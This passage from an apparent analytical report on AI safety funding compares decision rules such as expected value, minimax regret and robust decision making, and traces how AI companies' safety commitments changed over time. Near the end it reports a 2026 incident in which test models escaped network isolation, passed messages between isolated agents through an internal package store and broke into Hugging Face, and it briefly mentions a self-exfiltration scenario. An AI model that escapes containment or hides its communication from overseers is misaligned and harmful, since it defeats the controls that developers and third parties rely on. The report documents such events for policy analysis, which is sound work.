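| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 20 hours | 22 months |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 186 hours | 43 months |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 500 hours | 75 months |

At the current rate, the funder is already almost two months late in starting the work. If the doubling time were seven months, close to the rate Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, the funder would have more than a year and a half before the work had to begin. The 12-month row shows the result if progress slowed sharply.

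The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date of the danger by about four months at 3.6 months per doubling.

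It is harder to know whether the trend will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Equal increases in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

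The largest disagreement is about how well the horizon reflects real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he puts METR's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work.

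A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or 25 months at METR's rate. The choice of measure could therefore shift the timing by more than the two-year lead time. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply, which would leave still more time. But reliability in office work is not always the right standard for danger, because an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success.

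Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still lag behind people on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Dangers that depend on good judgement may therefore arrive later than the time horizon suggests. But this weakness also means that people still have to design the tests that would give a warning, and training those people takes time.

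Evaluators have not tried to warn of dangers two years ahead. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose low risk for the dangers it studied if trends held. METR based this judgment on an aggressive extrapolation of the time horizon over the next six months, and could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

A funder can shorten the work that remains when a warning comes, even though it can't make forecasts reach further ahead. If a pilot has already recruited the staff and built the test facilities, so that only six months of work remain, the horizon will grow about threefold before the protection is ready, instead of a hundredfold. A six-month forecast would then give enough time to finish the work.

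## Regret and robust plans: choosing without agreed probabilities

The expected-value and option-value arguments both start from a probability of danger. Break-even points help a divided board only when all its members' estimates fall on the same side of them. In the three-policy example, a member who puts the probability of danger at 5 per cent should vote to wait, and one who puts it at 70 per cent should vote for the full programme. Weighting losses by probability can't settle their dispute. The board could instead use minimax regret, which requires the table of losses but no probabilities.

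### The regret table

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. Despite its name, regret measures a gap between outcomes and not a feeling:

regret of a policy in a state = its loss in that state − the smallest loss any available policy has there

The decision maker finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy with the smallest one. In the example, the smallest available losses are 0 if danger never comes, 20 if it comes late and 40 if it comes early. Subtracting these from each policy's loss in the same case gives the regrets.

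| Policy | No danger | Late danger, with warning | Early danger, without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Pilot | 2 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Full programme | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The full programme came last on expected loss, but it is the best choice under minimax regret. At worst, a funder who chooses it wastes 10 units on a danger that never comes, while a funder who waits could end up 60 units worse off than necessary.

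Economists and climate researchers both use the minimax regret rule. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how researchers can turn data into advice, reports that theorists of policy choice have used the minimax approach more than any other since 2004, usually with regret as the measure of loss. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures from the published literature and finds that minimising the largest regret favours faster cuts. The study averages over uncertain parameters within each structure and uses regret only for the disagreement between structures, for which there are no agreed probabilities. A safety funder could likewise use averages for things that have a track record, such as how long it takes to train researchers, and regret for the rest.

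### Maximin and precaution

Maximin is an older rule that people often confuse with minimax regret. It picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest losses in the example are 100 for waiting, 62 for the pilot and 40 for the full programme, so maximin also picks the full programme, though the two rules could easily disagree if the numbers were different.

Suppose the board adds a fourth state, in which the danger comes early and safety work is useless. The harm is then 100 whatever the funder does, so waiting loses 100, the pilot 102 and the full programme 110. The maximin choice is now to wait, because the other policies add their own cost to the same harm. The regrets in the new state are only 0, 2 and 10, which leaves every policy's largest regret unchanged, so the minimax regret choice is still the full programme.

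The rules also differ in how much spending they justify. If the full programme cost more but worked no better, it would remain the best choice under maximin until its cost reached 32 units. Under minimax regret, the pilot would become the better choice at 16, because regret also includes the money wasted if no danger comes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link climate and the economy, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

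*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives a general formula for choosing between two treatments when researchers can put only upper and lower bounds on their effects. The formula also applies to two research approaches. Suppose, with invented figures, that approach A would prevent between 30 and 50 per cent of the harm and approach B between 10 and 90 per cent. A funder using maximin would pick A, because its worst case is 30 per cent and B's is 10. But a funder who picks A could miss out on 60 percentage points of protection, if A prevents 30 per cent and B would have prevented 90. A funder who picks B could miss out on at most 40, if B prevents 10 per cent and A would have prevented 50. A funder using minimax regret would therefore pick B.

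Under minimax regret, a funder who can divide the money should split it between A and B, while under maximin all of it should still go to A. Manski's formula gives B 60 / (60 + 40), or 60 per cent, of the money. If each approach's protection rises in proportion to its share of the money, this split falls at most 24 points short of the best choice.

The same reasoning applies to the size of a programme. If losses change linearly from the pilot to the full programme, maximum regret is smallest two-thirds of the way along. A programme of that size costs about 7.3 units, and its maximum regret is also about 7.3, compared with 10 for the full programme.

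The precautionary principle is less exact than either rule. Under its strong form, governments should guard against a possible harm even if nobody has shown that it will occur. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids every option, since acting and not acting both carry risks. For example, a government that slows AI to prevent a catastrophe may also delay the cures that Bostrom's calculation depends on.

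Sunstein kept a narrower version for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities, they should compare the worst case under each policy and choose one that avoids a much worse outcome, provided it isn't extremely burdensome. The full programme in the example passes this test because it improves the worst case by 60 units and costs 10. Sunstein's version is close to maximin with a limit on cost, but regulators have to judge where to set the limit. Minimax regret avoids that judgement by counting money and harm in the same unit, which is open to dispute when the harm is a catastrophe.

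### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a peculiar weakness. Suppose the board is also considering a fourth policy, speeding up AI development. If there is no danger, the benefits arrive sooner and the loss is −15, which is a gain. If there is a danger, the policy makes things worse, with a loss of 60 if the danger comes late and 120 if it comes early. The smallest loss in the no-danger column is now −15 instead of 0, so the other policies' regrets in that column rise by 15.

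| Policy | No danger | Late danger, with warning | Early danger, without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed up | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait | 15 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Pilot | 17 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Full programme | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The rule rejects speeding up by a wide margin. Yet adding that option changes the rule's choice from the full programme to the pilot, although neither policy has changed.

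Under minimax regret, the board should still fund the full programme if speeding up would gain 12 or less. It should fund the pilot if the gain is between 12 and 58, wait if it is between 58 and 80, and speed up only if it is above 80. Adding the option to speed up can therefore change the board's choice even when speeding up isn't chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. The rule violates a principle that Amartya Sen later called property alpha: the best option on a long list should still be the best on any shorter list that includes it.

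Defenders of the rule say that a new option is also new information. Before the board considered speeding up, an unnecessary full programme wasted 10 units. Afterwards, the board knows that it would also be giving up a gain of 15. Manski describes regret as a measure of the loss from not knowing the true state, and that loss does increase when a better choice was available. Lempert and colleagues used regret for a more practical reason, that decision makers don't want to look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives they had. Officials do face questions afterwards about what else they could have done.

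This explains why the regrets rise, but not why the board should change its mind about the two remaining policies. A board that has ruled out speeding up is choosing between the same outcomes as before. The pilot is still 8 units better than the full programme if there is no danger, 2 units worse if the danger comes late and 22 units worse if it comes early.

The defence is stronger when the board might really choose the extra option. An AI company could speed up its own development, so it gives something up when it prepares for a danger instead. A foundation that pays for safety research usually can't speed up development and should leave that option off its list. Either board can run the calculation with and without each disputed option. If the answer changes, the members should debate that option openly, because otherwise whoever writes the list could steer the result by adding a policy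 that nobody intends to adopt.

### Who writes the list of scenarios

The list of possible states matters as much as the list of policies. Manski notes that decision theory covers only "known unknowns", the states the decision maker has thought of. Under minimax regret, any state on the list can also determine which policy is chosen, however unlikely that state is.

An opponent of the full programme could add a scenario in which a large safety programme causes a disaster, perhaps because its published findings help someone build a dangerous system. Suppose waiting loses 0 in this scenario, the pilot 2 and the full programme 110. The full programme's largest regret rises to 110, so the board should choose the pilot. A supporter could then add a scenario in which only the full programme can prevent a loss of 1,000. The regrets of waiting and the pilot rise to about 990, so the board should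 choose the full programme again. Each side can keep inventing larger disasters. An expected-value calculation would multiply each loss by a tiny probability, but minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so it counts each loss in full.

Manski's safeguard is to consider only credible states of the world, based on plausible theory and the available data. This would exclude pure inventions, but someone still has to decide which states are too far-fetched to include, and that is a rough judgement of probability. For AI, that judgement is one of the main points in dispute, since some experts would leave loss of control off the list and others would put it at the top.

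People can also influence the result by controlling the evidence. *Identification Design* (2025) examines a standard model in which a decision maker with limited information chooses between treatments. Someone who controls that information can make any single treatment the one with the smallest maximum regret, but cannot bring about every choice if the decision maker can mix treatments. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, which gives funders a practical reason to seek independent tests and divide their money.

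### A compute rule chosen by regret

The second of the two papers by Gan contains the most detailed application of minimax regret to AI safety spending. It models how an AI lab's division of computing power affects the chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows how safety research will work during the takeoff period, so Gan asks how well a regulator could do by fixing the division in advance.

He considers 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. One is his main scenario, nine change one feature of it, and three combine several changes. They cover how productive the research is, how well its findings apply to stronger models, whether its results depend on the amount of compute it gets or only on its share of the total, whether danger continues after the takeoff period, and whether safety work also advances capability. He then searches 11,804 fixed divisions of compute for those that stay within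 the limits on lost services and delay under all 13 sets. The regret of each one is the difference between its probability of catastrophe and the lowest probability a regulator could have achieved by knowing which set of assumptions was true and choosing from the same divisions.

If lost services are limited to 11.5 per cent and customers can later use all the compute that capability research frees, the chosen rule gives 50 per cent of compute to capability research, 14.5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. The table shows how this rule performs under eight of the assumptions.

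| Assumption about safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed rule | Excess over an informed choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main scenario | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.00 points |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.00 points |
| Half of early knowledge lost by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0.00 points |
| Results depend on the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% | 0.00 points |
| Full danger continues after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 points |
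| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.44 points |
| Results depend on the amount, and safety work advances capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.90 points |
| Weak research, lost knowledge, and safety work advances capability | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0.24 points |

In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, fixing the rule in advance adds at most 0.28 points of risk at any of the budgets Gan tries. In the three cases where safety work does advance capability, the worst excess ranges from 4.8 to 8.4 points, depending on the budget and on what happens to the freed compute. When Gan also varies the model's other parameters, the worst excess is between 7.2 and 10.7 points if safety work advances capability and at most 1.13 points if it doesn't.

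The cause is mainly financial. If safety research also improves AI models, customers get better services sooner and lose less when the lab moves compute away from them. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the same limit, but one who doesn't know has to choose a rule that stays within the limit even if safety research doesn't improve the models. Under the 11.5 per cent limit, learning whether safety work advances capability would therefore reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether the research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it. Gan assumes that this knowledge is free and perfect, so the result shows which question matters more in his model but doesn't measure the value of a study.

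A plan can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the danger continues after the takeoff period, the fixed rule has no measurable regret, but catastrophe is 99.25 per cent likely. Differences in probability also shrink near 100 per cent, so regret can be low because no available option would have helped much. Gan notes that measuring regret in total hazard instead could change the ranking in such cases.

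The comparison also leaves out some of the disadvantage of a fixed rule, because the informed regulator has to keep the shares constant too. In the main scenario, spending early reduced the risk by almost 7 points more than a constant share did. Not knowing how research works makes a much smaller difference, except when safety work advances capability. Gan also counts only extra risk as regret, so wasted compute doesn't count against a rule unless customers' losses exceed the limit. His exercise can help a regulator divide a given budget, but not decide how large the budget should be.

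### Robust Decision Making

Lempert and his RAND colleagues wanted a method that would help people improve their options as well as choose between them. They developed Robust Decision Making around the year 2000. Instead of agreeing on a forecast and then finding the best policy for it, analysts test policies in a very large number of simulated futures and look for the ones in which each policy fails. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the method with a study by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. The steps were:

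1. Build a model. Theirs simulated many different energy users, whose decisions affected the economy and so influenced later decisions.
2. List the policies. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
3. Set a plausible range for each uncertain input. A computer search then selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range.
4. Run the policies and record their regrets. To keep this manageable, they varied the five inputs that mattered most and held the others at their averages.
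5. Find the conditions in which each policy does badly. The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences, and if technologies either became cheaper at scale or taught their users something.
6. Ask how likely those conditions would have to be. The combination was the better choice when such conditions and severe climate damage both had at least a moderate probability.
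7. Search the full range again for futures that overturn the result. If there are any, revise the policies and repeat the analysis.

Participants consider probabilities only at step 6, when they already know which ones affect the decision. They need to agree only on whether each of these is above or below the threshold where the decision changes, not on an exact figure. This is the same idea as a break-even point, applied to thousands of futures instead of three.

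In the three-policy example, analysts using this method would quickly find that the pilot does badly in only one state, an early danger without warning. They would then look for a better pilot, perhaps one with money set aside and agreements signed with laboratories in advance, so that it can expand in weeks. Minimax regret only compares policies already on the list, and the most useful result of an analysis is often a new policy.

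Lempert's team has said that Robust Decision Making presents the main trade-offs for people to consider but doesn't determine the best strategy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, emphasises this role and argues that using several competing models and involving the public could repair the conversation between experts, officials and the public. A board still needs a way to choose, and the usual recommendation is robust satisficing, or picking the policy that does acceptably well in the widest range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

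### Two challenges to robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this rule avoids probabilities. Saying that a policy succeeds in "more" futures requires some way to measure the set of futures, and counting them equally looks much like giving them equal probabilities.

In the three-policy example, the number of states in which each policy performs acceptably depends on how the board divides the states, so the ranking can change without any new evidence. RAND researchers usually define acceptable performance as low regret, so suppose that a regret of 5 or less is acceptable. The pilot is acceptable if there is no danger or a late danger, and the full programme is acceptable if the danger comes late or early, so each is acceptable in two states out of three. If the board splits "no danger" into two states, one where AI progress stalls and one where AI proves easy to control, the pilot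 is acceptable in three states out of four and the full programme in two. If the board instead splits "early danger" into a cyberattack and a loss of control, the full programme is acceptable in three states and the pilot in two.

One possible solution is for the board to count how many reasonable sets of probabilities, rather than how many futures, give each policy an acceptable expected result. Savage had already objected that anyone who gives weights to several sets of probabilities can average them into a single set, which the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply. If the evidence is too poor to support any one set, then no set is correct, and the weights aren't probabilities of being correct. They aren't sure that this will persuade everyone. The reply also can't defend the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

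They also have to explain why we should look for a policy that is acceptable in many cases rather than one that is best in as many cases as possible. They compare the choice to an election in which each reasonable set of probabilities has a vote. If 60 per cent of voters want a tax combined with a subsidy and 40 per cent want only a tax, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins with 40 per cent. Splitting does no harm if people can vote for every option they find acceptable, because most supporters of one version will also accept the other. Looking for acceptable policies has the same advantage, which matters because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

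The advantage disappears if "acceptable" means low regret, because regret depends on the list of policies. In the three-policy example, the pilot and the full programme were each acceptable in two of the original three states. If the board adds speeding up as an option, the pilot's regret when there is no danger rises from 2 to 17. The pilot is then acceptable in only one state, and the full programme ranks first. Adding the same option changed the minimax regret choice in the opposite direction, from the full programme to the pilot.

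Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a standard that stays fixed when the list of options changes, such as a maximum loss. They think this suits catastrophes especially well. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it and everyone's regret was therefore zero. Gan's case with 99.25 per cent risk and no measurable regret is similar.

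A fixed standard is useful only if its level is well chosen. If the board accepts losses up to 40, the full programme passes in all three states, while waiting and the pilot each pass in two. If it accepts losses up to 65, the pilot also passes in all three, so the rule doesn't distinguish between the two programmes. If it accepts no more than 5, the full programme fails in all three because it costs 10. The level has to come from a judgement about how much harm society can bear, but people can at least debate that without forecasting AI. Even so, Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have proved that robust satisficing is right, since other ways of counting votes might work better.

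### Use on AI policy

Few studies apply these methods to AI policy. Gan's exercise uses minimax regret, but it relies on a single model with 13 assumptions, so it is much narrower than the search Lempert has in mind.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies the thinking behind Robust Decision Making to AI companies' safety policies. He finds that these policies focus on preventing harm and include little about how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, such as one in which an AI model copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The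 authority in charge could then look for gaps before a crisis. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Mengesha's argument adds a reason to prepare together. In experiments where a group has to invest enough to avoid a catastrophic threshold, people stop investing when they don't know where the threshold is, even if they all want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. A registry could reassure them about what the others intend to do. Mengesha proposes the registry as a way to gather plans, and doesn't test any policies in simulated futures. He accepts that prevention still has the highest expected value against existential risk, and asks only whether the next unit of effort might achieve more elsewhere.

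One reason for the lack of worked examples may be that AI policy researchers have fewer models to simulate. The climate study could draw on 100 published model structures. The few models of AI catastrophe depend on figures like the ones Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so thousands of simulations would mostly explore one group's assumptions. Nordström (2021) raises a deeper difficulty in *AI under great uncertainty*, a study of whether and how public bodies should use AI to make decisions. She argues that policymakers may not have identified all the options and consequences, or even settled where the decision begins and ends. If so, they can't complete the lists of policies and futures that all these methods require. Repeating the analysis as new options emerge helps, but some may still emerge too late.

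### Three verdicts on the same table

The three arguments give different advice about the example, though all of them use the same losses.

| Argument | Choice | What the choice depends on | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Pilot | A 90 per cent chance of no danger | A much higher chance of danger favours the full programme |
| Option value | Pilot | A late danger gives a warning, and the pilot can expand | A pilot that can't expand loses to waiting |
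| Minimax regret | Full programme | Every listed state counts, whatever its probability | A tempting extra option favours the pilot |

Expected value and minimax regret give different weight to the case where no danger comes. The expected-value calculation gives that case a 90 per cent chance, so the 8 extra units that the full programme would waste there are decisive. Minimax regret does not take that chance into account. The full programme has the lowest expected loss only if danger is much more likely, so a board that follows minimax regret spends as much as someone who believes danger is that likely, even if none of its members do.

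The board can treat the full programme as insurance. At the original probabilities, its expected loss is 6.6 units higher than the pilot's, but it reduces the largest possible regret from 22 to 10. Members who trust the probabilities will consider the added expected loss high, while members who regard them as guesses may think the lower regret justifies it.

Option value and minimax regret lead to different choices here because a danger might arrive without a usable warning. If the board were certain that every danger would come with one, it could remove the early danger from the table. The largest regrets would then be 20 for waiting, 2 for the pilot and 10 for the full programme, so the pilot would be the best choice under minimax regret too. A board can therefore decide between the two methods by judging whether a dangerous ability could credibly appear before anyone had time to respond,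 without settling the philosophy of regret. That possibility is hard to rule out because AI tests currently give little advance warning.

The arguments also differ in how much they depend on safety work being effective. A board using expected value would switch to waiting if the pilot were a fifth less effective, but a board using minimax regret would make the same choice even if it added a state in which safety research fails completely. The regret argument is therefore useful to a funder who can't measure effectiveness. But a board using it would also keep choosing a programme that almost certainly doesn't work, as long as its list of states includes one in which the programme does work.

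## How AI companies have committed resources in advance

An AI company can commit to safety work in two ways. It can set aside a fixed share of its money, staff or computing power and use it whether or not a danger appears. It can also promise to add safeguards or stop work if a model reaches a stated capability.

Committing a fixed share of resources resembles the expected-value argument, since the company pays even if no danger ever comes, while promising to spend most of the money only after a warning resembles the option-value argument.

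### The 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Gan records that OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work. No such systems existed yet, and no AI company had promised early safety spending on this scale before.

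OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which excluded any compute it acquired later. Spread evenly over four years, the pledge came to 5 per cent of the July 2023 total each year. If the company's total compute grew tenfold, the whole pledge would equal 2 per cent of the new total.

The team doesn't seem to have received even that. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team never received close to 20 per cent. Leike resigned the same month. Consistent with Kahn's report, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, moving its work into other research groups.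 An expected-value calculation assumes that the money gets spent, but outsiders had no accounts they could use to check whether it was.

Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called in the journal *Science* for companies and public funders to devote a larger share, at least a third of their AI research and development budgets, to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, not the result of a calculation like Jones's. The proposal also covers more than OpenAI's pledge, since "ethical use" includes problems that already exist.

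### A research share is not a safety share

According to Gan, the 2026 accounts of one leading AI company show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent a similar share of its 2024 compute budget on research and development, about $5 billion of $7 billion.

Both figures include training the next model and running experiments to improve it, so a company could spend 73 per cent of its compute this way without doing any safety research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks, but he does not give a number. "Efforts" could mean money, staff or compute, and the three shares might be very different.

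If a company spent 73 per cent of its compute on research and gave a third of that to safety, safety would get about 24 per cent of the total. That is almost five times the share Gan assumes at full speed, and close to the 25.8 per cent that safety gets in the first stage of his two-stage schedule.

It would be hard to check whether a company had kept such a promise. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, because safety work can also make models more capable. A company under pressure could meet a fixed share by relabelling existing work as safety research.

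### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described promises that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability. The company names the safeguards that the capability would require and agrees to delay release or development if it needs more time to prepare them. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model.

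Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can accept the same promise, because those who think it is far off don't expect to pay for it soon. He also thought the promise gives a company a commercial reason to develop safeguards early, since the company must delay any model that reaches the threshold before they are ready. He accepted that both the tests and the safeguards were immature and expected companies to revise their commitments as they learned more. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

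Three developers had already adopted if-then commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that each company's policy sets conditions for halting development and deployment if its safeguards are inadequate. The policies also provide for tests during training, before release and after release. These tests cost money from the start, so an if-then commitment always includes some early spending, which makes it closer to the pilot in the three-policy example than to waiting.

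### How the promises to stop changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

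Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the promise to pause but added a wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the risk.

In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and withdrew its general promise to stop unilaterally. It kept a commitment to delay in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it believes it has a significant lead over its rivals. It also promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

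- Tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had become less willing to regulate AI.
- One company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states.

It added that the world might become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI revised these rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability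 to persuade or manipulate people.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for loosening its rules in response to a rival. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. At the "Critical" level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. Under the version quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a model that reaches an alert threshold leads to a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve, so reaching the threshold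 doesn't determine what the company will do.

| Company | First promise | Later change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay mainly when it has a significant lead (2026) | Stopping alone may not make the world safer |
| OpenAI | No release above "medium" remaining risk (2023) | May loosen requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards (2025) | A rival's release can change the risk |
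| Google DeepMind | Hold deployment or development, or add precautions (2024) | Adoption may depend on other developers (2025) | Some safeguards protect society only if every developer uses them |

All three companies left themselves room to loosen their commitments if a rival goes ahead without safeguards. The reasoning is sound for each company taken separately, because holding back a second dangerous model prevents less harm when one is already available. But competition also makes stopping expensive, so the promises are weakest when a company would most want to break them. The policies are also less independent than they look, since a single reckless release could loosen all three.

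### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter standard than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous enough to require this standard, as it had with every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 was.

The evidence included a trial in which people without expertise wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. The result made it hard to keep assuming that the model gave no serious help. But the trial could not show how much the model would help a real attacker, because the groups were small and writing a plan is much easier than laboratory work.

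Anthropic responded with automated classifiers that block dangerous answers about such weapons, and with more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. In January 2026 Amodei said the classifiers accounted for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some models. The classifiers also block some answers that legitimate researchers could have used.

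OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It applied its safeguards for "High" capability even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for that level. One monitor flagged conversations about biology, and a second, more capable one checked whether an answer was dangerous.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes, versions of models with some guardrails removed, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the monitors' reasoning. This took custom engineering work, and counting only the share of compute spent on safety would leave out that staff time. By December 2025 OpenAI was extending the approach to hacking. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short notice for Bloomberg Government,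 that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk while it strengthened them for defensive work.

Both companies acted without estimating the probability of the danger, much as a board using minimax regret would. The low cost of the precaution made this easier. A company that spends 5 per cent of its running costs on a precaution can still sell the product, so the 2025 decisions are weak evidence that it would also stop training on similar grounds.

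### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI took its most disruptive measures after a security breach in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, its models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an internal store of software components to exchange messages and reach the internet.

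The same month, OpenAI paused employees' access to another model, which was built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research work that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

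OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that a break-in had already happened, so spending to prevent another addressed a demonstrated risk. The second was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI reached that view on 7 August and extended its monitoring of Astra in response. It announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that further tests had confirmed the level, so it had again applied safeguards before it had proof.

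Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in. The early treatment of Astra partly supports this. But OpenAI had not extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools before the incident, and it rebuilt its research environment only afterwards.

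OpenAI let some Astra training and evaluation continue under the new security requirements, even though the framework seemed to call for a complete halt. By 11 September, it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

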